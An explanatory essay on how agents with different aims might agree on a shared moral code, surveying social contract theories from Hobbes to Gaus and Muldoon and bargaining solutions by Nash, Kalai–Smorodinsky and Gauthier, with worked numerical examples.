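# Negotiating a Shared Moral Code: Social Contracts and Simple Rules among Agents with Different Aims

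## What a shared moral code is and why agents with different aims might want one

A moral code is a set of rules that forbid or require certain kinds of action and otherwise leave each agent free to pursue its own aims. Such a code could include "do not steal" and "pay your taxes". People might arrive at common rules by agreement, through a social contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* traces this idea to Protagoras and Epicurus in ancient Greece, and its modern form to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. Since the 1950s, philosophers have also used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to ask more precisely which rules agents with different aims would agree to, and why they would agree to any.

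In *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, an essay about both artificial and human agents, DeLesley Hutchins (2024) imagines three agents that have to live alongside one another: a paperclip maker, a trader and a conservationist. The paperclip maker wants to turn the universe into paperclips and will do anything to achieve this, including killing or subjugating anyone who threatens its power. The trader wants profit, but earns it only by selling at prices its customers consent to. The conservationist wants to preserve biodiversity and will use any nonviolent means.

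The agents are heading for a fight that would harm all of them. The paperclip maker has to change the most. Its neighbours cannot live safely beside it, so they have reason to band together and destroy it, which would end its paperclip making. If it gives up killing, it can buy steel from the trader and keep making paperclips. The trader's customers stay alive and its property is safe from theft. In return, it will probably have to accept limits beyond its rule of consensual prices, which still allows monopoly, harm to bystanders and lies about the goods. The conservationist has to give up its nonviolent tactics of theft and election hacking, and in return its neighbours will not kill it.

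The conservationist gains the least of the three. Hutchins pictures it looking on helplessly while the trader sells steel to the paperclip maker. That is better than a war, but the conservationist might well have hoped for a code that included a rule about habitats.

One benefit of a shared moral code is that everyone can put less effort into self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the social contract, the economist James Buchanan argued that people without common rules put effort into guarding what they produce, and that all of them can produce more once they limit predation. But every new restriction also binds the agents who asked for it, so Hutchins expects them to stop adding rules when the rules begin to get in the way of their own objectives.

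### Objective, strategy and code

An objective is what an agent is trying to bring about. It may be selfish, altruistic or neither. Hutchins assumes that agents "generally act selfishly", but he means only that each pursues its own objective, and the conservationist's objective is hardly selfish in the everyday sense. A strategy is a plan that picks out what to do in each situation the agent may face. A moral code rules out some actions and leaves the agent to choose among the rest. For example, a ban on theft doesn't determine what the trader sells or where the paperclip maker digs for iron, so both can obey it fully while doing different things for different reasons. At one extreme, the empty code rules out nothing and amounts to anarchy.

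Obligations fit this definition a little less easily than prohibitions, since a duty to pay taxes prescribes an action. But that duty leaves the agent's other choices open. A code with enough duties would leave only one option at every turn, which would make it a strategy. Agents with different objectives have good reason to want a code that leaves them many more options.

Rules about actions are also more practical than rules about objectives, because agents can see what others do but usually cannot see what they ultimately want. The trader can check whether the paperclip maker has killed anyone without knowing why it wants so much steel. Hutchins requires the parties to agree only on the rule itself, not on their reasons for accepting it. For example, the conservationist may support a ban on killing out of reverence for life, while the trader may support it to avoid losing customers.

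### Measuring what each agent stands to gain

Game theorists describe what an agent wants by assigning each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Utility here does not mean pleasure or money. The paperclip maker's utility rises with the number of paperclips, and the conservationist's with the number of surviving species. In simple games, only the order of the numbers matters. Where strength of preference matters too, theorists measure it by looking at choices between gambles, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). If an agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. This method does not put two agents on a common scale, so a utility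 of 2 for the trader cannot be compared with a utility of 2 for the conservationist.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. An arrangement is mutually beneficial if it leaves every party better off than at that point. For Hutchins's agents the disagreement point may be open warfare, but it can be much milder. In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) describes two friends with different moral views. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, eats meat, and does not think that animals matter morally. They agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty as long as he gives up meat. Their disagreement point is that she keeps giving about $100 a year and he keeps eating meat. Both prefer the deal, because Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth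 the small sacrifice of giving up meat, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

A swap between two friends benefits both for the same reason as in Hutchins's example. Because their objectives differ, each side can give up something that matters less to it in exchange for something that matters more. The swap is not yet a code, though, because it sets no general rule.

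### A dilemma, a convention and a bargain

Agents may fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit all of them. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit illustrated it in 1977 with two soldiers manning mortars in a mountain pass as the enemy advances. If both stay, they stop the advance but will almost surely be injured. If both flee, the enemy overtakes and captures them. If only one flees, he escapes unharmed while his comrade dies holding the pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory gives these outcomes the following utilities, with Soldier 1's number first.

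| | Soldier 2 stays | Soldier 2 flees |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Soldier 1 flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Soldier 2 stays, Soldier 1 gets 3 by fleeing and 2 by staying. If Soldier 2 flees, Soldier 1 gets 1 by fleeing and 0 by staying. So Soldier 1 does better to flee whatever Soldier 2 does. Soldier 2 reasons in the same way, so both flee and each gets 1, when each would have got 2 if both had stayed. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only his own choice.

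If both soldiers obey a rule against fleeing, both move from 1 to 2. If only one obeys it, he gets 0, which is worse than having no rule. Each soldier therefore has reason to accept the rule on condition that the other does. The same table fits the trader and the paperclip maker if "stay" becomes "leave the other's property alone" and "flee" becomes "raid it". Their objectives have nothing in common, but the argument uses only the order in which each of them ranks the four outcomes. Hutchins assumes that the payoffs among his agents look broadly like this. Each agent is still tempted to break the rule, since 3 is more than 2, and why an agent would keep a code after agreeing to it is a separate problem.

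Choosing which side of the road to drive on is much easier. Game theorists call it a coordination problem. Suppose two oncoming drivers each get 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are Nash equilibria, meaning that once one is in place, no driver gains by breaking it alone. France drives on the right and Japan on the left, and neither choice is a mistake. This is true wherever the drivers are going and whatever they plan to do there.

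Some coordination problems involve more risk. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who settles for a hare gets 2, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. The stag is better for both hunters, but the hare is safer. The philosopher Brian Skyrms thinks this game should be central to social contract theory. However, the hunters agree on which outcome they prefer, and their difficulty is trusting each other to pursue it.

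In a bargaining problem, the agents disagree about which outcome to settle on. In the encyclopedia's example, Claudia and Laura can each claim or leave a bottle of wine. If only one claims it, she gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both leave it, both get 0. If both claim it, they fight and each gets −1. When each simply picks one action, there are two equilibria, and in each of them one woman takes the whole bottle. The other still does better than she would in a fight, but each woman would rather be the one who gets the bottle. Splitting it is the obvious solution, but once they can claim any share they like, every division that uses up the bottle is an equilibrium, whether ninety-ten or fifty-fifty.

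Codes can be like the bottle. Suppose the trader and the conservationist are considering two codes. A bare code bans violence and theft, and a green code also bans clearing forests. The numbers here are invented, and having no agreement is worth zero to both.

| | Trader | Conservationist |
|---|---|---|
| **No agreement** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bare code** | 3 | 1 |
| **Green code** | 1 | 3 |

Either code would benefit both parties, but they rank the two in opposite orders. Pointing out that cooperation is beneficial will not settle which code to choose, because both parties already accept this. The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that this situation is normal. He held that parties as varied as real people can agree that some social contracts are better than none, but will be left with several acceptable contracts and no common ranking of them.

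How much the disagreement matters depends partly on what people are deciding. Hobbes could plausibly say that everyone prefers life under government to life under anarchy, but the same people would not all agree on whether the government should fund the arts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the social contract similarly notes that people who all prefer a given moral code to no code may still disagree about its particular rights and duties.

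Bargaining is the hard case for agents with different objectives. The two soldiers want the same outcome, and the drivers barely care which one they get. The trader and the conservationist have trouble agreeing because their objectives differ, and the trader likes the bare code for the same feature the conservationist objects to. An agent that loses little if talks fail can also hold out for more. Game theorists have proposed several formal solutions for where such a bargain should end, and these sometimes differ.

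Choosing a real code is a bargaining problem, and keeping to it afterwards is often a prisoner's dilemma. Hutchins's assumption about payoffs describes keeping to a code better than choosing one. He does acknowledge the bargaining when he writes that consensus may take some horse-trading, and that some agents will reluctantly follow a code they disagree with.

### What the argument assumes

Hutchins lists his assumptions and, in a sequel, *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, looks for cases where they fail. His argument requires a group, since a lone agent has nobody to agree with. Beyond that, it depends mainly on three assumptions.

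One condition for a shared code is that cooperation produces gains, so that agents who cooperate do better over time than agents who do not. This can fail when a population splits into groups that deal mainly with their own members. One group's gain is then another's loss, a pattern Hutchins blames for most of the wars in history. But he notes that fighting is wasteful, so rival groups usually have at least peace to gain from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* adds that there must also be some scarcity or other ground for competition. Agents who already had everything they wanted would hardly need rules.

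Hutchins also assumes that the benefits of cooperation are useful for almost any objective. Money, status, computing power and freedom from interference help an agent whether it wants to make paperclips or save species. The assumption fails for an agent whose objective is to harm another member of the group. Someone bent on revenge does not want his enemy protected, even in exchange for his own protection. John Rawls and David Gauthier, two of the main modern theorists of the social contract, held that spite and vengeance make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible, and set such motives aside as irrational, even though they are common.

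Mere opposition is much less of an obstacle to agreement than spite, because people who are diametrically opposed on one issue can still gain from a deal if there is something else on which they are not. Ord describes two co-workers, one about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and the other about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. Both also approve of the aid charity Oxfam, so both would think it better to send Oxfam the whole $2,000. Even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, and so values the two opposing gifts as equivalent to $500 for their own cause, each will accept the deal if they value a dollar to Oxfam more than 25 cents to that cause.

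The remaining assumption is that agents can communicate and can state their codes in a form that others understand. This does not hold between a householder and the ants in the kitchen. The ants would do better to leave than to be poisoned, and the householder might happily put food in the garden to be rid of them, but neither side can propose this to the other. Many formal models also lack communication. In the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can cooperate or defect but cannot propose a rule, which is one reason Hutchins wants richer simulations.

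### What agents would agree on, and what is right

Knowing which code a group would agree on doesn't settle whether the agreement makes that code morally right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* makes a related distinction between two uses of the word "morality". Used descriptively, it refers to a code that some group or person actually puts forward or accepts, while used normatively, it refers to the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. Anthropologists can report a morality in the descriptive sense without endorsing any of it.

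The two questions can have different answers even when everybody gains. If the conservationist is weak and the other two are strong, the three may settle on a code that lets the stronger two clear every forest, and the conservationist may accept it because war would be worse. Rawls described such outcomes as "to each according to his threat advantage" and did not think them fair. Some theorists hold that an agreement reached under suitable conditions makes a rule right, while others treat it only as evidence that the rule is right.

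Hutchins tends to treat the questions as one. In *Morality as Cooperation Part I* he presents morality as a set of social rules that promote cooperation, and in the second part he calls the paperclip maker "clearly evil" because nobody could allow everyone to behave as it does. On this account, an action is good if the members of the group would generally do better when all of them are allowed to take it. But somebody has to decide who the members are. Slaveholders could have agreed on a code among themselves, gained from it and kept it faithfully, without giving the people they enslaved any say in it. Hutchins thinks the group should be as large as is practical, but admits that he cannot give a clear reason for this from first principles.

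## The social contract as a model of moral agreement

Requiring everyone's actual agreement would rule out the slaveholders' code, but also nearly every other code, since hardly any society has asked all its members. Most modern social contract theorists therefore ask what people would agree to under conditions the theorist describes. In the general schema for such theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the social contract, imagined parties choose rules in a specified setting. Their choice gives real people reason to endorse and follow those rules, but only to the extent that they can share the parties' reasons.

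To see why the last condition matters, suppose a theorist imagines slaveholders meeting and choosing a code because they profit from it. The people they enslave cannot share that reason, so the imagined meeting gives them no reason to comply.

Theorists also have to decide how closely the parties should resemble real people. Real people have biases and false beliefs, which is a reason to imagine parties who reason better. But parties who are too idealized could leave out protections that real people need. For example, if perfectly informed parties would have no religious beliefs, they would see no need to protect freedom of religion, which real people need because they disagree about religion.

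### Contractarians and contractualists

Contractarianism, which descends from Hobbes, is the view that moral rules are those agents would accept to advance their own aims. Contractualism, which descends from Kant, is the view that moral rules are those people can justify to each person as an equal. Not everyone uses the words this way. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) called the whole tradition of Locke, Rousseau and Kant "contractarian" and placed Rawls in it.

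Contractarians want to answer someone who doubts that morality deserves any attention, so the parties to their contract may not rely on moral judgments. If the trader accepted a ban on theft because theft is wrong, the argument would give the paperclip maker no reason to accept the ban. Contractualists instead begin with people who already regard one another as free and equal, and ask which rules suit them.

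The contractarian approach should produce rules that hold up even among people with no goodwill. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that a few self-seekers can lead everyone else to behave the same way, so rules may need to restrain the self-seekers even where most people are decent. But people who trust each other may find such rules wasteful, as two honest neighbours would if they had to pay for a guard. Hutchins's agents know little about one another's objectives, so the contractarian approach is the more natural one for them.

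### Hobbes hands disputes to a sovereign

Hobbes leaves people's objectives as they are. He begins with a state of nature, where there is no government, people compete, and each person judges his own disputes. Life there is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". Whatever else people want, they all prefer peace to this. They therefore agree to give a sovereign with absolute power their rights to settle their own disputes and to defend themselves, and the sovereign makes and enforces the rules. The philosopher Jean Hampton called this an "alienation contract", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism.

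On this account, the parties need to agree only on who decides. The trader and the conservationist can keep disagreeing about forests as long as both obey the sovereign's ruling. But the sovereign may rule badly, and the worse the state of nature, the worse the government the argument can justify. The same encyclopedia entry notes that the argument could legitimize totalitarianism.

Locke pictured a more peaceful state of nature and concluded that rational people would reject absolute rule. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the parties to his contract know their sex, wealth and social position. Most of them, including all the women, could rationally give up their equal political rights to gain the benefits of political society, leaving only a small class of propertied men to vote and hold office. Rawls thought this outcome unjust and blamed it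 on what the parties knew, because the rich could use knowledge of their own advantages to demand better terms.

### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls's remedy, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is to place the parties behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their class, race, sex, talents, wealth or objectives. A party cannot tell whether it is acting for the trader or for the conservationist. The parties choose principles for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and system of property.

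The parties need something to aim for when they choose. Rawls supplies a list of "primary goods" that are useful for almost any way of life: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. The parties also know general facts about psychology and economics. They take a list of conceptions of justice from the history of philosophy, compare them two at a time, and choose the one they prefer to all the others. Because they all have the same information and motives, they have nothing to bargain over, and one party's choice can represent everyone's.

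Rawls argues that the parties to the contract would put equal basic liberties first and fair equality of opportunity second. Within those limits, they would choose the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if these benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible.

Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, before Rawls, and reached a different result. His chooser considers a society of *n* people and assumes an equal chance, 1/*n*, of becoming any of them. A rational chooser, he holds, maximizes expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If the members' utilities are u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, the sum is

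(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ,

which is simply the average. So the chooser picks whichever society has the highest average utility. The encyclopedia counts Harsanyi as a contractualist because his parties choose under a moral constraint, but he regarded his theory as utilitarian.

A course handout from Pomona College (2022) gives an example in which the two approaches lead to different results. It uses numbers to show how well five people, A to E, would do under two sets of principles.

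| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set One** | 10 | 45 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 43 | 10 |
| **Set Two** | 60 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 65 | 40 | 20 |

Harsanyi's chooser takes Set One, because 43 is more than 40. A chooser who follows the maximin rule, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, takes Set Two, because 20 is more than 10.

Harsanyi thought maximin absurd as a general rule. Suppose someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that they would have to fly to. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. He made a similar complaint about the difference principle. If a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, the principle favours a patient who will die of cancer within months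 over one who would recover completely. This example is weaker than the flight, because Rawls designed the principle for basic institutions, not individual medical decisions.

Rawls held that maximin makes sense only under special conditions, including having no reliable way to estimate probabilities, and he did not recommend it for ordinary life. Behind the veil, he wrote in a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, there seem to be "no objective grounds" for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If someone can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if she loses, his choice shows whether he thinks her chances are at least even or at most even. By the same reasoning, following maximin amounts to treating the worst outcome as nearly certain.

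The bet is a good argument for using probabilities, but it does not show that the probabilities behind the veil should be equal. Harsanyi also defended equal chances as an expression of the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. This supports the argument in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) that the two men disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory. On Moehler's reading, Rawls was modelling autonomy and reciprocity, and Harsanyi was modelling impersonality.

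Rawls's case does not rest on maximin alone either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he used the rule to argue against the principle of utility, and later said that it could not by itself justify the difference principle. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a position between these two principles, which gives the worse off extra weight but not absolute priority. She too relies on a version of the equal-chance assumption, which *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* calls untenable.

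The two veils also differ in whether they hide people's objectives. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone wants and is ignorant only of which person he will be. Every desire therefore counts, including racist desires that an unjust society has encouraged. Rawls hid people's desires partly to prevent this, since he wanted principles for judging desires as well as institutions.

Harsanyi's method also requires comparing one person's utility with another's. He thought this was possible because the same psychological laws govern all humans. Comparing my utility with yours means asking how satisfied I would be with your circumstances, your biology and your life history. We do something like this when we decide which friend would enjoy a present more. It is much less clear how to make this comparison with the paperclip maker, whose psychology may follow quite different laws.

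### Scanlon and reasonable rejection

T. M. Scanlon removes the veil of ignorance, so his parties know who they are and what they want, but he asks them to be reasonable. They are looking for principles that others who share this aim could accept. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement.

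One tests a principle by asking what burden it would place on each person and what burdens the alternatives would place on others. Suppose a rule lets the trader dump waste in a river that a villager drinks from. The villager objects that the water will make him ill, and the trader objects to a ban because he would have to pay for a filter. The villager can reasonably reject the rule, because his burden is much heavier than the trader's. Scanlon compares such objections one person at a time, whereas Harsanyi would add them up, so for Harsanyi enough small savings for the trader's customers could outweigh the illness.

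People keep their different aims under Scanlon's test, but only some of those aims can support an objection. Spite cannot, and the conservationist cannot reject a principle simply on behalf of a habitat, because Scanlon allows only objections based on what a principle would mean for some individual. The conservationist would have to identify someone whose life would be damaged by the loss of the habitat. Critics may fairly ask how much of the answer is already contained in the word "reasonably". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some readers think Scanlon's theory really rests on natural rights that exist before any contract.

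### The cost of making the parties alike

Rawls acknowledged that he needed to restrict the parties' knowledge to get a definite result. Gaus thought this created a serious difficulty for the whole approach, which can be set out as follows:

1. People need a social contract because their objectives and values differ.
2. A useful model should pick out one code for them to live by.
3. Parties who differ as much as real people do will rank the possible codes differently, and reasoning alone will not bring them to a single choice.
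4. To get one code, then, the theorist has to make the parties alike.
5. But the parties' choice gives real people reasons only if real people can share the parties' reasons, and the theorist has removed many of the considerations that real people care about.

The model therefore gives a definite answer at the price of its hold on the people who needed one.

Rawls can reply that the veil removes only what is irrelevant to justice. This is convincing for race, sex and inherited wealth, but much less so for objectives. A conservationist may grant that its wealth should not affect the rules and still insist that the value of forests should affect them. Rawls offers it primary goods, which it can use to protect forests, but agreeing that such goods are useful does not settle how a society should distribute them. In Scott's *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, a symposium on a book by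 the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, Gaus argued that Rawls gets substantive principles only by assuming a fairly egalitarian outlook, which excludes much of the democratic public.

### Gaus and the set of acceptable codes

Gaus's solution is to give up the second premise. People do not have to reason their way to a single code if their society can settle on one in some other way.

Gaus's *Précis* (2013) summarizes his theory, which begins with "Members of the Public", moderately idealized versions of real people who keep their own values. Each member compares proposed rules in pairs and decides which are worse than having no rule on the matter. Gaus discards every rule that any member finds worse than none, which leaves a set that all of them can accept. He then applies a version of the Pareto principle, removing a rule if everyone prefers some alternative to it. The members still disagree about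 which of the remaining rules is best.

Social life can then lead to agreement where argument could not. Take the invented payoffs for the trader and the conservationist from the earlier table, and suppose that each of them meets other agents at random and gains only when both sides follow the same code. If more than three quarters of the others follow the bare code, even the conservationist does better by following it, because getting 1 in most meetings is worth more than getting 3 in the few that remain. The trader would likewise join the green code if more than three quarters of the others followed it. Game theorists call this an impure coordination game, since everyone wants to coordinate but they disagree about which code to coordinate on.

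Gaus holds that the rule people converge on becomes the one justified rule for that society, although they could have converged on another rule from the set. He also thinks people can reduce the need for agreement by dividing up authority. Rights of property and conscience give each person a sphere in which she decides by her own values. For example, the conservationist can keep its own land wild without persuading the trader that wilderness matters.

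A rule may have spread because the powerful adopted it first, so it is unclear why history should have this authority. Gaus can answer that spreading does not justify an unacceptable rule, since only rules from the acceptable set qualify. His test is also harder to pass than a comparison with war, because each member asks whether a rule is better than having no rule on that particular matter. The conservationist could therefore reject a rule about forests without risking the ban on killing. Still, being better than no rule is a low standard, and someone who does badly under the rule that spread might reasonably want a further justification for it.

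### Muldoon and the uses of disagreement

Gaus shows how people can live with their differences, while Muldoon wants to make use of them. He thinks that people with different perspectives notice different problems and are good at solving different ones. A theorist who assumes the parties are alike loses this benefit.

His procedure starts with a search for moral beliefs that many different perspectives support. These beliefs constrain the next step, a bargain over rights in which any group can refuse terms that leave it no better off. Communities then try out new arrangements on a small scale, and others can copy the ones that work. Nobody has to regard the resulting contract as final.

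Scott gives the example of Devil's Tower in Wyoming, where some Lakota hold rituals and other people climb. A believer in traditional Lakota religion may care far more about having the site to herself during a ritual than about the right to preach in public places. She might gladly give up some other public benefit if the climbers stayed away at those times. A uniform list of rights does not allow for this exchange, even though both sides could gain from it, as in Ord's moral trade.

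Gaus was sympathetic to the project but doubted that people with deep moral disagreements could learn much from one another's experiments. Muldoon had compared them to scientists exploring a landscape for its highest points. That comparison works if the explorers agree about height. If Alf scores a social arrangement at 100 and Betty scores it at 0, his discovery is useless to her. Muldoon replied that Alf can report the arrangement's separate features and let Betty weigh them herself. For instance, a town that tries worker-owned firms can publish what happened to wages, hours and output, and a socialist and a libertarian can both learn from the figures. This reply seems right for many practical questions, but it helps less when people describe even the facts differently, and Muldoon accepts that perspectives must overlap to some extent.

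The philosopher Cynthia Stark raised a different problem in the same symposium. She argued that a contract cannot both include everyone and morally justify its rules. If the parties must treat each other as equals, someone who believes in a caste system has no reason to accept the result. But if the parties may want anything at all, their agreement shows only that the rules suit them. Oppressive rules would probably still fail, since their victims could refuse them, but nothing would rule them out in principle.

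Muldoon largely accepted this but denied that it was a defect. He replied that people who disagree about morality still have to live together, and assuming an agreement they do not have will not help them. His answer suits agents like Hutchins's, who may share no moral beliefs, but it depends heavily on each party's power to refuse. Moehler has proposed a two-level compromise, in which people first look for a morality they can share and fall back on rules of mutual advantage where they find none.

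### Whether an imagined agreement binds anyone

Older versions of the social contract relied on consent, and David Hume attacked them in 1748. He argued that people are not bound by their ancestors' promises, and that staying in a country does not show that a person has agreed to its government. In a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, Hume considers a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. To say that this peasant freely chooses to stay, Hume argues, is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority, though he can leave only by jumping into the ocean.

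Imagined agreements avoid this objection but invite another. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, when I did not know its value, and on Tuesday I learn that it is worth much more. The fact that I would have agreed on Monday does not make it fair for a court to force me to sell at that price on Wednesday. Dworkin thought that the veil of ignorance had the same flaw, because principles that are a sensible choice for someone who knows nothing about himself may be a poor one once he knows his talents.

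The usual reply is that the imagined agreement creates no obligation and only shows what reasons people already have. Dworkin's own example is a poker game in which two players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One says that the other would have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand. This does not commit the other player to anything, but it is a reminder that throwing in the hand is fair and that only someone with a winning hand would object. Rawls similarly said that the original position embodies conditions "we do in fact accept". Gauthier, a contractarian, treats the contract as a thought experiment for finding out what rationality requires.

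This answers the charge that theorists are inventing promises, but it makes the contract look less important. If throwing in the hand is fair, we can say so without imagining any agreement. Dworkin similarly objected to Rawls that if some principles are obviously unfair, we can reject them directly, without a veil of ignorance. The best defence is probably that people often accept several conditions without seeing what they jointly imply, and imagining a choice under all of them is a way to find out. The result then has force only for those who accept the conditions. The conservationist can agree that it would have chosen a certain code if it hadn't known that it cared about forests, and ask why it should ignore that concern now.

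Actual agreement has nearly the opposite weakness. If I promise to bring you a case of mineral water every Monday, Stark observes, I am bound to bring it, but my promise does not make bringing water a good policy. Promising you stolen bicycles would not make delivering them a good policy either. Gaus's theory draws on both kinds of support. The reasons of the Members of the Public determine which rules are acceptable, and because people actually follow one of those rules, each person has grounds to expect the others to follow it.

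## Bargaining over which rules to adopt

Gaus leaves the choice among acceptable codes to history, whereas bargaining theorists try to calculate which agreement rational parties would reach, given what each stands to gain. Their textbook cases involve dividing money or goods, but the same methods can apply to rules, because a rule also leaves each party better or worse off. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, give the example of fishermen who negotiate informal rules for a shared fishery.

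Suppose a logging firm and a conservation trust share a forest. If they reach no agreement, they obstruct each other and both get 0. They are considering four rules, each stricter than the one before. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | Firm's gain | Trust's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: no logging beside the river | 20 | 2 | 22 | 40 |
| **B**: also no logging among the oldest trees | 14 | 7 | 21 | 98 |
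| **C**: also no logging on the northern hills | 9 | 11 | 20 | 99 |
| **D**: the firm may take only fallen trees | 2 | 12 | 14 | 24 |

As with the bare and green codes, both parties gain from every option but rank the options in opposite orders.

### Adding up the gains

The simplest method is to choose the rule with the highest sum, which is rule A. For a fixed group, the rule with the highest sum also has the highest average, so Harsanyi's chooser would also pick A.

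The trust has little reason to accept this. It would get 2 when it could hope for as much as 12, and it doesn't benefit from the firm's large gain.

The sum also depends on how the parties measure their utilities. Since their utilities have no common scale, the trust could multiply all its numbers by three and still describe its preferences accurately. The sums for A, B, C and D would then be 26, 35, 42 and 38, and the choice would move from A to C. To defend A, the parties would need to show that one unit of utility for the firm equals one unit for the trust.

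### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, found a method that needs no such comparison. He imagined two rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences fully. He then set out conditions, or axioms, that their agreement should meet:

1. Efficiency: they do not settle for one agreement if another would give both of them more.
2. Symmetry: if the possible gains look the same from both sides, they gain equally.
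3. Independence of scale: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change the agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if they would choose an agreement from a large set of options, they would still choose it after losing some of the other options.

Nash proved that only one solution satisfies all of these, namely the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the agreement gives them utilities u₁ and u₂, and the disagreement point gives them d₁ and d₂, they maximize

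(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

In the forest this leads to C, with a product of 99 against 98 for B. Tripling the trust's numbers triples every product, so C still comes first. But the margin is so small that a slightly higher estimate of B's value to either party would reverse the result.

The product is zero whenever one party gains nothing, however much the other gains. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person maximizes the sum, but the product is highest when they take five each, which the first person has some reason to accept.

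Nash's proof assumes that, besides the four options, the parties can agree to a lottery between rules, such as a 50 percent chance of B and a 50 percent chance of C. In the forest example, the highest product then comes from a lottery that gives B a 47.5 percent chance and C a 52.5 percent chance. This lottery is worth 11.375 to the firm and 9.1 to the trust, so the product is about 103.5.

This lottery also shows how the proof works:

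1. Since scale does not matter, measure the firm's gains in units of 11.375 and the trust's in units of 9.1. The lottery is now worth exactly 1 to each.
2. On these scales B is worth about 1.23 and 0.77, and C about 0.79 and 1.21. Both pairs add up to 2, and A and D add up to less. No option can exceed 2, because mixing a little of it with the lottery would then produce a higher product than the maximum.
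3. Imagine a larger set of options that contains all the real ones, looks the same from both sides, and also has no pair adding up to more than 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the parties would choose 1 each from this larger set.
4. That choice is also available in the real, smaller set. By the independence of irrelevant alternatives, they would choose it there too.

If the parties can choose only among four whole rules, this proof no longer applies. They can still compare products, but they need another reason to do so.

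### Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative concession

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975, which also takes account of the most each party could gain. In the forest, that is 20 for the firm and 12 for the trust. No rule gives both parties their maximum, so the solution gives each the same fraction of it. With lotteries, an 80 percent chance of B and a 20 percent chance of C gives the firm 13 and the trust 7.8, which is 65 percent of the maximum for each.

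Gauthier arrived at the same place by thinking about concessions. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he supposed that each bargainer starts by claiming the most she could get and then compares what she is giving up with what the others are giving up. If a party's best possible utility is m, its utility under the agreement is u, and its disagreement utility is d, its relative concession is

(m − u) / (m − d).

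Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession makes the largest concession as small as possible.

| Rule | Firm's concession | Trust's concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0% | 83% | 83% |
| **B** | 30% | 42% | 42% |
| **C** | 55% | 8% | 55% |
| **D** | 90% | 0% | 90% |

Among whole rules, this leads to B. If the trust asks for C instead, the firm can answer that it would give up 55 percent of what it could have had, while under B the trust would give up only 42 percent. If lotteries are allowed, each party concedes 35 percent, and the outcome is the Kalai–Smorodinsky point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the social contract notes that the two solutions are equivalent when there are two parties.

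Relative concession does not depend on scale either, because tripling the trust's utilities leaves its percentages unchanged. But it violates Nash's fourth condition. If a new law rules out A, the most the firm can hope for is 14, so at B it concedes nothing and the trust still concedes 42 percent. At C the firm concedes 36 percent and the trust 8 percent. The choice therefore moves from B to C, even though the parties would not have adopted A anyway.

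This could be reasonable, since what counts as a concession depends on what was possible. But it gives the firm a motive to keep an extreme proposal under consideration so that B looks generous.

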